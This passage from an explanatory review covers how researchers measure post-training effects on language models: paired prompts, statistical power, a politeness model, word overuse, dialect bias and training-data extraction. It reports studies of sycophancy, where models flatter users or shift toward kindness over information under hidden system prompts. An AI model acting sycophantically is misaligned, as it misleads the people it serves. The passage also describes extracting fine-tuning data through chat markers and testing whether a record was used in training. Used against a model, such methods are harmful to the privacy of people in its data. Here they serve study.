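- In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers reversed it for half of the samples, so that the bias would roughly cancel.
- For *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the researcher wrote 6 to 20 versions of each question and combined the results. Writing "God" with or without a capital letter sometimes changed the answers.
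- *QSTN* (2025) compares eight ways of obtaining survey answers from ten open-weight models and reports significant differences between them.
- *Framing the Narrative* (2026) supplements multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, which are closer to how people use chatbots.

Translation is harder to correct for. If a model seems more conservative in one language than in another, the cause may be the model or the translated questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* acknowledges that its main comparison can't separate the two.

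### Paired prompts

To test whether a model responds to one feature, a researcher can write two prompts that differ only in that feature. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) includes a pair that asks whether Tony Blair is honest and trustworthy and then whether Gordon Brown is. Another pair asks about affirmative action for racial minorities and for women. The letters A and B swap meanings between runs so that a model's bias toward one letter can't produce a difference.

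Researchers write many such pairs of prompts, give the model each prompt in a new conversation, and measure the difference between its responses to the two prompts in each pair. Most faults in the wording affect both responses equally, so they cancel out. Sharma and colleagues used this method in their sycophancy tests on poems.

A gap shows that the feature affects the answer, but not that tuning caused that effect. If the matching base model is available, the researcher can run the same pairs on it and subtract the base model's gap from the tuned model's. A gap of 10 points in the tuned model and 2 in the base model would mean that post-training added 8 points.

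### How many trials a comparison needs

Because answers vary at random, small studies can easily find differences that don't exist or miss ones that do. Suppose that a tuned model agrees with a user's claim in 60 of 100 trials and its base model in 50. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100)

The square root is 0.07, so the margin is about 14 points and the interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. Tuning might have raised agreement by about 24 points, or slightly lowered it.

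Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it really exists. For true rates of 60% and 50%, the number of trials for each model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 385

Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples the requirement, to about 1,560 trials each.

These formulas assume that the trials are independent. Asking one question 385 times establishes only how the model answers that question in that wording. If the researcher sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, the repeated answers will be nearly identical and add almost no information. A claim about sycophancy in general needs many different questions, and the analysis has to treat repeated answers to the same question as related. Separately, if a researcher compares a model with 60 demographic groups at the usual 5%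 threshold, about three comparisons will look significant by chance alone.

### A cognitive model of politeness

Counting answers doesn't explain how a model balances competing aims, such as honesty and kindness. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this balance with a formula that psychologists developed to explain polite speech in people. In their test, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on something they made, such as a cake or a poem. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases. For a one-star cake, "amazing" would be kind but false, while "not amazing" would hint at the truth.

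The formula assumes that the speaker gives each phrase a value and is more likely to choose phrases with higher values:

probability of a phrase ∝ exp(α × (ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression))

Information is high if the listener can work out the true rating from the phrase, and kindness is high if the listener will infer a good rating. Impression measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number φ describes that balance, from 0 for entirely kind to 1 for entirely informative. The three weights ω show how much each aim counts, and α shows how consistently the speaker picks the most valuable phrase.

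Murthy and colleagues first asked each language model which phrases could truthfully describe which ratings. They then searched for the values of φ, ω and α that best explained its choices. For the commercial models, they tested the fitted values on choices they had held back from the fitting. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values, so the formula captured a real pattern in the answers.

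The commercial models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In each family, the researchers compared a model without extended reasoning with a reasoning model on low and medium settings. The reasoning models projected a more informative balance, with φ higher by about 0.23 on the low setting and 0.21 on the medium. This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models in each family also differed in other ways, according to the researchers' list of versions. For example, OpenAI's were o4-mini and a version of GPT-4o, which presumably had different training.

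When a system prompt told the models to make someone feel good, the fitted values changed to a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy, with high weight on appearing kind and little weight on information or on kindness itself. The same model could therefore look sycophantic or frank depending on instructions that ordinary users would not see.

The researchers also tuned open-weight models themselves. They combined two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two feedback datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO) to make eight versions. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight placed on information, while training on HH-RLHF increased the weight placed on kindness. Most of the change occurred in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or algorithm.

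Murthy and colleagues attribute this lasting difference partly to pretraining, but the experiment can't establish that. Both starting models had already gone through their developers' post-training, so private tuning data may have caused some of the difference. PPO also used a reward model whose training data included parts of both datasets, which probably made the two datasets harder to tell apart. The fitted weights describe choices among eight polite phrases, not the reward that a developer used in training, which researchers try to recover by other methods.

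### Models that change or disappear

To detect changes in a tuned model over time, a researcher can save a set of questions and settings and run them again every month. Running the same questions on an open-weight model provides a useful check, because its weights stay fixed. If its answers also change, the fault is probably in the researcher's own software.

An early example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the later version was less willing to answer opinion questions. Accuracy fell partly because the June version less often followed instructions to work through a problem step by step, so the drop didn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics.

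Such comparisons are easiest when a developer gives each version a dated name and keeps it available. Murthy and colleagues used a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for GPT-4o they used "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that OpenAI could attach to a new model at any time. Anyone who later repeated the test under that label might have tested a different model.

A change in behaviour may come from a new system prompt rather than a new model, as it did when OpenAI first tried to curb GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Companies can also use different system prompts in their apps and their APIs, so API results may not match what people see in the app.

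Companies eventually retire most commercial models. After that, researchers can reanalyse saved answers, but they can't try a new wording or test an objection that nobody had thought of in time. Studies of open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them.

### Access and terms at the main companies

In early 2023, Santurkar and colleagues could get log-probabilities from both base and tuned commercial models. Outsiders have less access to newer models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not offered the public a base version of GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI has returned log-probabilities for some chat models but not for its main reasoning models, Google has returned them for some versions of Gemini, and Anthropic's API has returned none. Outsiders can therefore see only the text Claude produces and can't measure what tuning changed.

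Standard terms generally let customers keep and publish the answers they receive, so an ordinary survey of a model is unlikely to break them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all prohibited customers from using outputs to develop competing models and from reverse-engineering their services. A university that trained an open model on thousands of Claude's answers could violate the first restriction even if its purpose was research. The second is vague enough to worry researchers who want to infer hidden details of a model from its answers. Terms change, so research teams need to keep a copy of the terms in force when they collect their data.

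### Different training, similar answers

All these methods describe behaviour, but only some can show that tuning changed it. Giving a survey or a set of paired prompts to a tuned model alone can't show this. Repeating the same queries each month can show that a service changed, but the cause could be new training or a new system prompt. Comparing a tuned model with its matching base model shows the combined effect of post-training, but not which stage was responsible.

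Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that little about a model's training can be inferred from its final score. They took survey questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and tuned three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. Some models went through only supervised fine-tuning, while others also went through DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) or both.

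On questions that the training had covered, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the training data did. A model that matches Democrats on 80% of such questions may therefore have learned from data in which Democrats' share was much smaller. The size of the exaggeration depended mainly on the training methods and their order, but it was also much smaller when the researchers had the models reason before answering.

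Models with different training could also reach the same score, but Liu and colleagues found that such models sometimes reacted differently to attempts to change their answers. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, versions that had leaned Republican since the first stage of training changed 2% of their answers, while versions that had started neutral and ended up leaning Republican changed 10%. Further queries can therefore reveal traces of a model's training history, but an outsider who measured 10% in a commercial model would not know which history produced it. The researchers could interpret the difference only because they had trained every version themselves.

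## Can researchers re-create the missing training step?

Some researchers try to repeat the part of a model's training that the developer kept private. They can ask new people for the kind of judgements the developer collected, or train a model on public feedback and see whether the behaviour they are studying appears. They can also study open projects that release a copy of the model after each stage of training.

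### Word overuse in Llama

Chatbots use words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than people do. One explanation is that annotators slightly preferred answers containing these words and training amplified this preference. Juzek and Ward tested this explanation on Meta's Llama 3.2 in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (August 2025), without seeing Meta's feedback data.

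The researchers first looked for words that had become more common during post-training. They took the first half of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had the base model, Llama 3.2-3B, and its tuned version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, continue each one. Each model wrote more than two million words. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in the tuned model's. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times per million in the tuned model's.

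The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves. The list is therefore a good guide to which words the tuned model overuses, but the size of each increase is less reliable. "Nuanced" rose 84-fold, but its base rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the base model's text, so one more use would have changed that figure a lot. "Radar" also made the list, apparently because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model kept to the topic.

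Next, Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer texts that contain the listed words. They scored each text by dividing each word's percentage increase by 1,000 and adding up the results. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. Juzek and Ward kept versions of similar length and removed any that contained one of the 21 best-known "AI words", because people had begun to react against those words. "Delve" was one of them, so the experiment did not directly test whether people prefer it.

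From the remaining versions, they chose 30 pairs whose scores differed widely, averaging 7.2 for the higher text and 1.7 for the lower. They recruited 400 people online from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since technology companies often hire annotators there. About 90% of the recruits were from Africa. They asked each recruit to compare 20 pairs, and 4,039 ratings remained after exclusions. The recruits chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

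### How far the 52.4% result can be trusted

A preference this small takes many ratings to detect. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 52.4% from an even split at the usual 5% threshold, the number needed is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.024² ≈ 3,400

The experiment had enough ratings by this standard, and a simple test gave a significant result (p < 0.01). Both calculations assume independent ratings, but the ratings came from little more than 200 people and covered only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and pairs, and it gave the same 52.4%. Its reported z-score of 33.2 implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, but that z-score compares the share with zero. Compared with 50%, the relevant baseline, the z-score is only about 1.5, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 55%. The experiment therefore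 does not rule out that people in general have no preference for these words.

The results for individual pairs also fit the explanation poorly. When the higher-scoring text contained "nuanced", recruits chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. These percentages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. If annotators' preferences caused the largest increase in the first step, recruits should have liked "nuanced" more than most words. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out as typical of AI, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and say that it needs further testing.

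Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 recruits (46.8%). Of these, 158 failed attention checks, 18 answered too fast and 11 completed too few pairs. Such rates are common in online studies, and removing people who click at random makes a real preference easier to detect. But they also suggest that annotators who skim may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed the recruits who behaved most like hurried annotators.

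Outsiders can't check how closely the remaining recruits resembled Meta's annotators. The recruits picked the research summary they preferred overall, without a developer's detailed guidelines, and earned about $15 an hour. The experiment had no comparison group from richer countries, so it can't show whether location matters. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect, location or the task itself explains the choices.

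The first step doesn't isolate human feedback either. Besides DPO, the tuned model had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training for tool use and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause word overuse. But SFT uses example answers, which can teach vocabulary directly, and Meta has said that most of the data it used to tune Llama 3 was model-generated. If an older model overused "nuanced", the tuned model could have learned to do the same from its answers.

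Even a firmly established preference would leave one step untested, because Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their ratings. The formulas behind RLHF show that a weak preference could be enough to create a strong habit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference implies a gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096, between the scores of two texts. The best possible tuned model then multiplies the odds of writing the preferred text instead of the other by

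exp(0.096 / β)

The odds rise 2.6-fold with β at 0.1 and about 120-fold with β at 0.02. The same annotators could therefore produce a barely noticeable habit or an obvious one, depending on a setting the developer chose. Real training won't match these figures exactly, because they assume the reward model captures the preference perfectly and training reaches the best possible result.

### The earlier experiment on "delve"

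An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no overall preference for or against overused words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) recruited 201 people from India to compare pairs of abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT-3.5, one with at least three of 21 overused words and one with none. The 607 usable ratings slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time, a significant difference. The remaining pairs showed no clear preference.

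This result doesn't contradict the later one, because 607 ratings give only about a 22% chance of detecting a preference of 52.4%. Juzek and Ward also thought that forcing ChatGPT to insert particular words had made some abstracts worse. Their second experiment avoided this problem by selecting from texts that Llama had written freely. But two freely written texts can differ in sentence structure and other features that also influence readers.

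The 2024 study did find some indirect evidence that tuning matters. Human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones were about equally predictable to Llama 2's base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the tuned version. The researchers also found that the overused words were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news, Wikipedia and several varieties of English than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and they weren't especially common in any variety of English. This makes pretraining text a less likely source of the overuse, although nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what ChatGPT was trained on.

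Later work sometimes states the finding more confidently than Juzek and Ward did. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites them as concluding that preference tuning is the most likely origin of words such as "delve". In 2025 they claimed that learning from human feedback "could be a primary source". The two experiments make that plausible, but neither shows that Meta's or OpenAI's annotators caused the overuse.

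### Training on public feedback

Researchers can test the effect of training directly if they use feedback that is already public. In March 2025, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, used this approach to study covert racial bias, which appears even when a prompt doesn't mention race. They compared a model's reactions to tweets in African American English and to versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. Each prompt quoted a tweet and ended with words such as "He is", and the researchers read the probability that the model gave to various personality traits as the next word. The score for a trait is

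average of ln(probability after the African American English text / probability after the Standard American English text)

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the first text and 0.1% after the second, the score would be ln 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons with three methods: DPO, a related method called ORPO, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. They repeated the DPO training with Mistral 7B as the base model, with three passes through the data, and with two other datasets, the PKU-SafeRLHF safety comparisons and 200,000 preference pairs from OLMo. They also trained on about 75,000 HH-RLHF samples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English.

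Before training, Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. That pattern remained after training with every method and dataset. DPO without earlier fine-tuning raised the trait scores by an average of 0.175, or a 19% increase in the ratio of the two probabilities. The increase was similar across traits, so it hardly changed which traits the model associated with each dialect. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 100,000 example answers, the average increase was only 0.053. Bias in response to explicit mentions of race changed more easily.

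Barnhart and colleagues' experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that current methods are inadequate for reducing covert bias. The researchers used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full training because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They acknowledge that full training might have had a larger effect. The public datasets also weren't designed to teach a model to treat dialects equally. Meta's own tuned version, Llama 3 Instruct, had a noticeably different pattern. Its scores varied less between favourable and unfavourable traits, but it associated nearly all traits more with Standard American English. Meta's private post-training evidently had an effect that training on the public datasets did not reproduce.

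A public dataset can fail to change a behaviour because its pairs contain little information about that behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed the answers quickly and sometimes by a large amount. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged but made support for immigration more likely.

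Preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed the models' positions less, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets often expressed nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the models' positions substantially. The answers in a company's private comparisons might also differ clearly in values, so a weak effect from public data can't rule out a strong effect from private data.

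### Checkpoints after each stage

Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy by testing the checkpoints that open projects such as OLMo publish after each stage of training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used the same method to study why chatbots give such similar answers. When he asked 105 models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

He then gave 96 one-word tasks, such as naming a tree, to each version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 and compared its answers with those of the 105 models. The second column below shows how unusual the answers were, in bits. One bit less means an answer is, on average, twice as common among the other models.

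| Version | Unusualness of answers | Share matching the most common answer | Chose "serendipity" when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.88 bits | 23% | 0% |
| After SFT | 2.44 bits | 54% | 14% |
| After DPO | 2.18 bits | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 bits | 57% | 2% |

SFT accounts for 92% of the total fall in unusualness, but part of that fall occurred because the base model had not yet learned to answer questions. To exclude that part, Parikh compared the probabilities the models gave to a short list of popular answers. The base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of the categories, and SFT did not change that figure. But SFT raised that answer's average share of the list's total probability from 44% to 58%. SFT therefore mostly strengthened preferences the model had acquired in pretraining.

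Because OLMo's training data is public, Parikh could also search it for "serendipity". The word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, several of them from a simulated tool that returns random words. He describes this as a correlation, since he did not retrain the model without those examples.

A result for one model may not hold even for another in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely OLMo 2 models spread their probability over possible continuations of a story. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced this spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

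The order of the stages also complicates the comparison, because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. If a behaviour changes little during DPO, DPO may have little effect on it, or SFT may already have produced most of the possible change. Olmo 3 allows a partial check, because some versions of its 7-billion-parameter model skipped both SFT and DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 versions of that model, including six that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

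Few developers release enough versions for such comparisons. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 77 open-weight models judge the similarity of objects as people do. SFT and DPO appeared to bring the models closer to human judgements, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had less effect. However, the researchers had checkpoints from only a few model families and did not treat this part of their results as a systematic analysis.

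### From open models to closed ones

A single open model can show that a mechanism is possible, or that a supposed cause is unnecessary. OLMo 3.1 began choosing "serendipity" after SFT and before any preference training, so a model can acquire a favourite word without anyone comparing its answers. This doesn't explain why commercial models favour the same word. In OLMo 3.1, the later stages reduced the word's share to 2%, far below the 46% average for the 105 models, so many of those models probably had different training. Parikh accepts that his results apply to commercial models only "by analogy".

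If several open models show the same effect, a closed model is more likely to show it too, but the size of the effect may be very different. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which chatbots overuse. It became more frequent after SFT in all five open model families they examined, and rose again after DPO in the two families with DPO checkpoints. It was also more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, by 14.7% in Tülu 3's preference data and 26.5% in OLMo 2's.

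These results suggest that preference data contributes to the habit. Yet the open models used the construction at most 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, and ten of the 12 versions used it less than half that often. The rate was 0.94 in the human reference texts and ranged from 2.38 to 8.68 in five commercial models. The open models therefore changed in the same direction but did not reproduce the overuse. Commercial developers may have used stronger preferences, more training or different example answers.

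Peng and colleagues tested what a reward model might favour by editing answers so that little changed except the construction. Three of five public reward models usually preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", even when the correction was unnecessary. One of the other two preferred "Y, not X". These edits avoid a weakness of Juzek and Ward's pairs, whose texts could differ in many ways. However, outsiders still don't know which of these reward models most resembles a company's own.

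A claim about a closed model needs evidence that connects its training to the open experiment. The developer might have disclosed that it used the same dataset or method, or the model might show a distinctive pattern that only the proposed cause predicts. Differences between companies' models are not enough to establish the cause. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different providers use em dashes at different rates, but attributes this to all of the providers' post-training decisions, including example answers and default system prompts, rather than to RLHF alone.

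Researchers can take the Llama base model that Meta started from, train it on public feedback, and compare the result with Meta's tuned version. A close match on many unrelated behaviours would make it more likely that the two models behave alike for the same reason, though different training can produce similar answers. A mismatch, like the one Barnhart and colleagues found, shows that the re-created training differs from Meta's in some important way.

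The best test of a suspected cause is to change it and train again. Peng and colleagues propose starting several training runs from the same SFT model, keeping the prompts and amount of training fixed, and editing the preference pairs so that only the suspect construction differs. Researchers could do the same for "nuanced" with OLMo. If the word became common only when the chosen answers contained it more often, that would show that the preference data caused OLMo's habit. To extend that conclusion to Llama, researchers would still need to know whether Meta's chosen answers had the same imbalance.

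## Can the feedback data or the reward be recovered from a tuned model?

Researchers can extract some post-training text from open-weight models, and they can estimate the reward behind a tuned model if they also have the version from before tuning. Neither technique produces a list of the comparisons people made.

"Recovering the feedback data" can mean extracting the text, determining whether a particular record was used, or inferring the reward learned from the records. The table applies each meaning to the record from Anthropic's 2022 project in which a worker preferred careful advice about introducing a dog to a cat over an answer with an invented statistic.

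| Target | What the researcher would learn | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The wording of the question, and perhaps of an answer | A way to make the model reproduce it, and the original dataset to confirm the match |
| Use of a record | That this exact record was in the training data | The record itself, and the probability of its answers under the tuned model and a reference model |
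| Reward | That training favoured careful advice over invented statistics | Answers or probabilities from the tuned model and its starting model |

### Extracting text from open models

Language models memorise some of their training examples and can reproduce them. Barbero and colleagues studied this in OLMo 2 because its tuning data is public, so they could compare the model's output with it. During post-training, a chat model learns special markers that show where a user's message starts. These markers normally don't appear in pretraining text, so a model given only the opening marker tends to write a question and answer like those in its post-training data. The researchers collected a million such texts from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and searched the 939,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples for the closest match to each.

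The number of memorised examples depended heavily on the definition of a match. String matching counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. Researchers commonly treat a score above 0.9 as memorisation. Barbero and colleagues preferred an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers. Texts that mean nearly the same thing get similar lists and a score close to 1.

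In one example, OLMo 2 generated a multiple-choice question asking for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training data contained the same question, the same correct answer (5184) and almost the same working, but different wrong options. The string score was 0.699, too low for the usual test to detect the match, while the embedding score was 0.986. Overall, string matching found almost no memorised examples, and Barbero and colleagues estimate that it undercounted them at least tenfold.

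That estimate depends on the threshold, which they set at 0.95 after reading samples at different scores. Texts that OLMo 2 wrote without the user marker still scored 0.857 on average, compared with 0.892 with the marker, so a fairly high score is normal for unrelated text. A match in meaning is also weaker evidence than a copied passage, because a model trained on many similar exercises can produce a new one that resembles a record outside its training data. Barbero and colleagues found that examples were more likely to be recovered if the training data contained several versions of them. The method is therefore better at showing what a dataset commonly contains than at finding an unusual record.

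### Retraining on the extracted text

To see whether the extracted text was useful, Barbero and colleagues used about 930,000 of the generated examples to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. They compared the result with the version the Allen Institute had fine-tuned on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.656 | 0.503 |
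| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.207 | 0.171 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.486 | 0.553 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 0.495 | 0.516 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.613 | 0.605 |
| Facts about less famous subjects (PopQA) | 0.236 | 0.249 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 0.596 | 0.592 |

Barbero and colleagues describe the performance as comparable except for instruction-following, which they think suffered because the extracted data contained too few examples of it. But the score for competition mathematics also fell, by about 18%. Some of the gains may be due to chance, because when the researchers repeated the original training themselves, the truthfulness score was 0.511 instead of 0.486.

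The scores don't show how much of the original dataset the researchers recovered. Training one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation, passes on abilities even if none of the answers was memorised from the original dataset. So a developer could use the extracted text to build a similar model, but a researcher who wanted to know what was in the original dataset would still have to check each example.

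The method also worked on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model tuned only with reinforcement learning, on mathematics questions with known answers. Barbero and colleagues got it to reproduce some of those questions word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers and doesn't directly train it to write the questions. Yet training had made many of the questions more probable, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the researchers don't know why.

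The two experiments recovered only fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning questions. OLMo 2 was also trained on 378,000 preference pairs, which Barbero and colleagues did not try to extract. A full preference record would be harder to recover because the model would have to reproduce two answers to the same prompt and some sign of which one was preferred.

The method doesn't directly apply to closed models, because the company's software adds the markers and users can't control them. Barbero and colleagues suggest that users might be able to imitate the markers, but they didn't test this. Even a successful attempt would be hard to verify. When they tried the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the model produced what looks like a training example, a programmer's question about a Python error. Alibaba hasn't published its tuning data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether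 the question came from that data or the model generated a new one.

### Why a reward model leaves few traces of its data

In RLHF, only the reward model trains on the comparisons. The chat model could learn to reproduce a sentence from them only if it happened to write something close to that sentence and received a high score.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, measured how much of the feedback data a tuned model memorizes. They used Google's Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and 6,554 short Python programs that a larger model had written for the experiment. In just over half of the programs, they removed a random line and labelled it as a good completion. In others, the good completion contained an invented file path that included a person's name, to imitate private information.

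After training, the researchers showed the model the code around each missing line. They counted the line as memorised if the model reproduced it with no more than 10% of the characters changed. A competent model can often guess a line of code, so they excluded any line that a control model not trained on these programs also produced. Their figures are therefore stronger evidence of memorisation than a similarity score alone.

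| Training method | Model | Lines memorised | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on the programs | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Programs used in a reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Identity preference optimization (IPO) | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model clearly separated good completions from bad ones, so the low figures don't mean that it failed to learn from the programs. The tuned model picked up general preferences from it rather than specific lines. In one run, Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model near its starting point, and the model began to answer every prompt with "#", the symbol that opens a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the programs, and every sampled line had a positive label, so the reward model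 had probably learned to score comments highly. An outsider could have discovered that preference from the tuned model's behaviour, but could not have recovered the programs behind it.

IPO, like the related direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chat model directly on preference data. The IPO results suggest that skipping the reward model exposes the data much more, but Pappu and colleagues ran IPO on Gemma models and reinforcement learning on Gemini Nano-1, so the difference may come partly from the models. They did not test DPO itself, and the IPO-trained models reproduced very few of the file paths. The finding that little reward model data is memorised is firmer, because it also held with a larger Gemini model and with Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

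A model can retain text it memorised in an earlier training stage after reinforcement learning. Of 319 lines that Gemini Nano-1 had memorised during fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorised afterwards. Some developers also use the preferred answers from feedback data as SFT examples, as Li and colleagues did with HH-RLHF, so an outsider might be able to extract some of those answers. The outsider would not get the rejected answers or any sign that a person had chosen between them.

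### Testing whether a record was used

A researcher who already has a record can test whether a model was trained on it, which is called membership inference. Preference training should make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less so, and the effect should be strongest for the exact pairs in the training data.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, turned this idea into a test called PREMIA. For each answer, they divide its probability under the tuned model by its probability under a reference model, usually the version saved after SFT. The score for a pair is

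(tuned / reference, for the chosen answer) − (tuned / reference, for the rejected answer)

Suppose tuning has tripled the probability of a pair's chosen answer and halved that of its rejected answer. The pair's score is the first ratio minus the second, or 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Another pair with ratios of 1.2 and 1.0 scores only 0.2, so the first pair is more likely to have been in the training data.

Feng and colleagues judged the test by the probability that a random training pair scores higher than a random pair from outside the training data. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. They compared models tuned with DPO and with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Li and colleagues also used. One dataset contained Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, and the other contained IMDB film reviews, where the more positive text counted as better.

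| Model and dataset | AUROC after DPO | AUROC after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B, IMDB | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The reward model gave Mistral's answers on Stack Exchange an average reward of −0.77 after PPO, compared with −1.95 after SFT and −1.04 after DPO. PPO had therefore changed the model substantially, so a lack of change does not explain the low PPO scores. The change still did not reveal which pairs the reward model had learned from, which agrees with the result of Pappu and colleagues, who used a different measure and different models.

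DPO doesn't always expose its data either. On the film reviews, Mistral learned to tell positive from negative text with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of a pass through the data. Feng and colleagues suggest that a large model learns such a simple rule without memorising individual pairs, so it treats new pairs much like the ones it trained on. Commercial preference data probably contains both easy and hard distinctions, so a test for whether a pair was used in training might work on only some of it.

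Later work found a weaker but still clear signal with much less training. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for 100 steps on pairs drawn from HH-RLHF, and an adapted version of PREMIA reached an AUROC of 0.80. The members were pairs drawn during training and the non-members were undrawn pairs from the same pool, so differences between two datasets can't explain the result. When they added artificial pairs that rewarded the model for withholding made-up private identifiers, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. The size of this fall is uncertain because each test had at most 100 members and the fall varied across kinds of pair. Still, it suggests that a developer could weaken the test, perhaps by accident, by mixing in other data.

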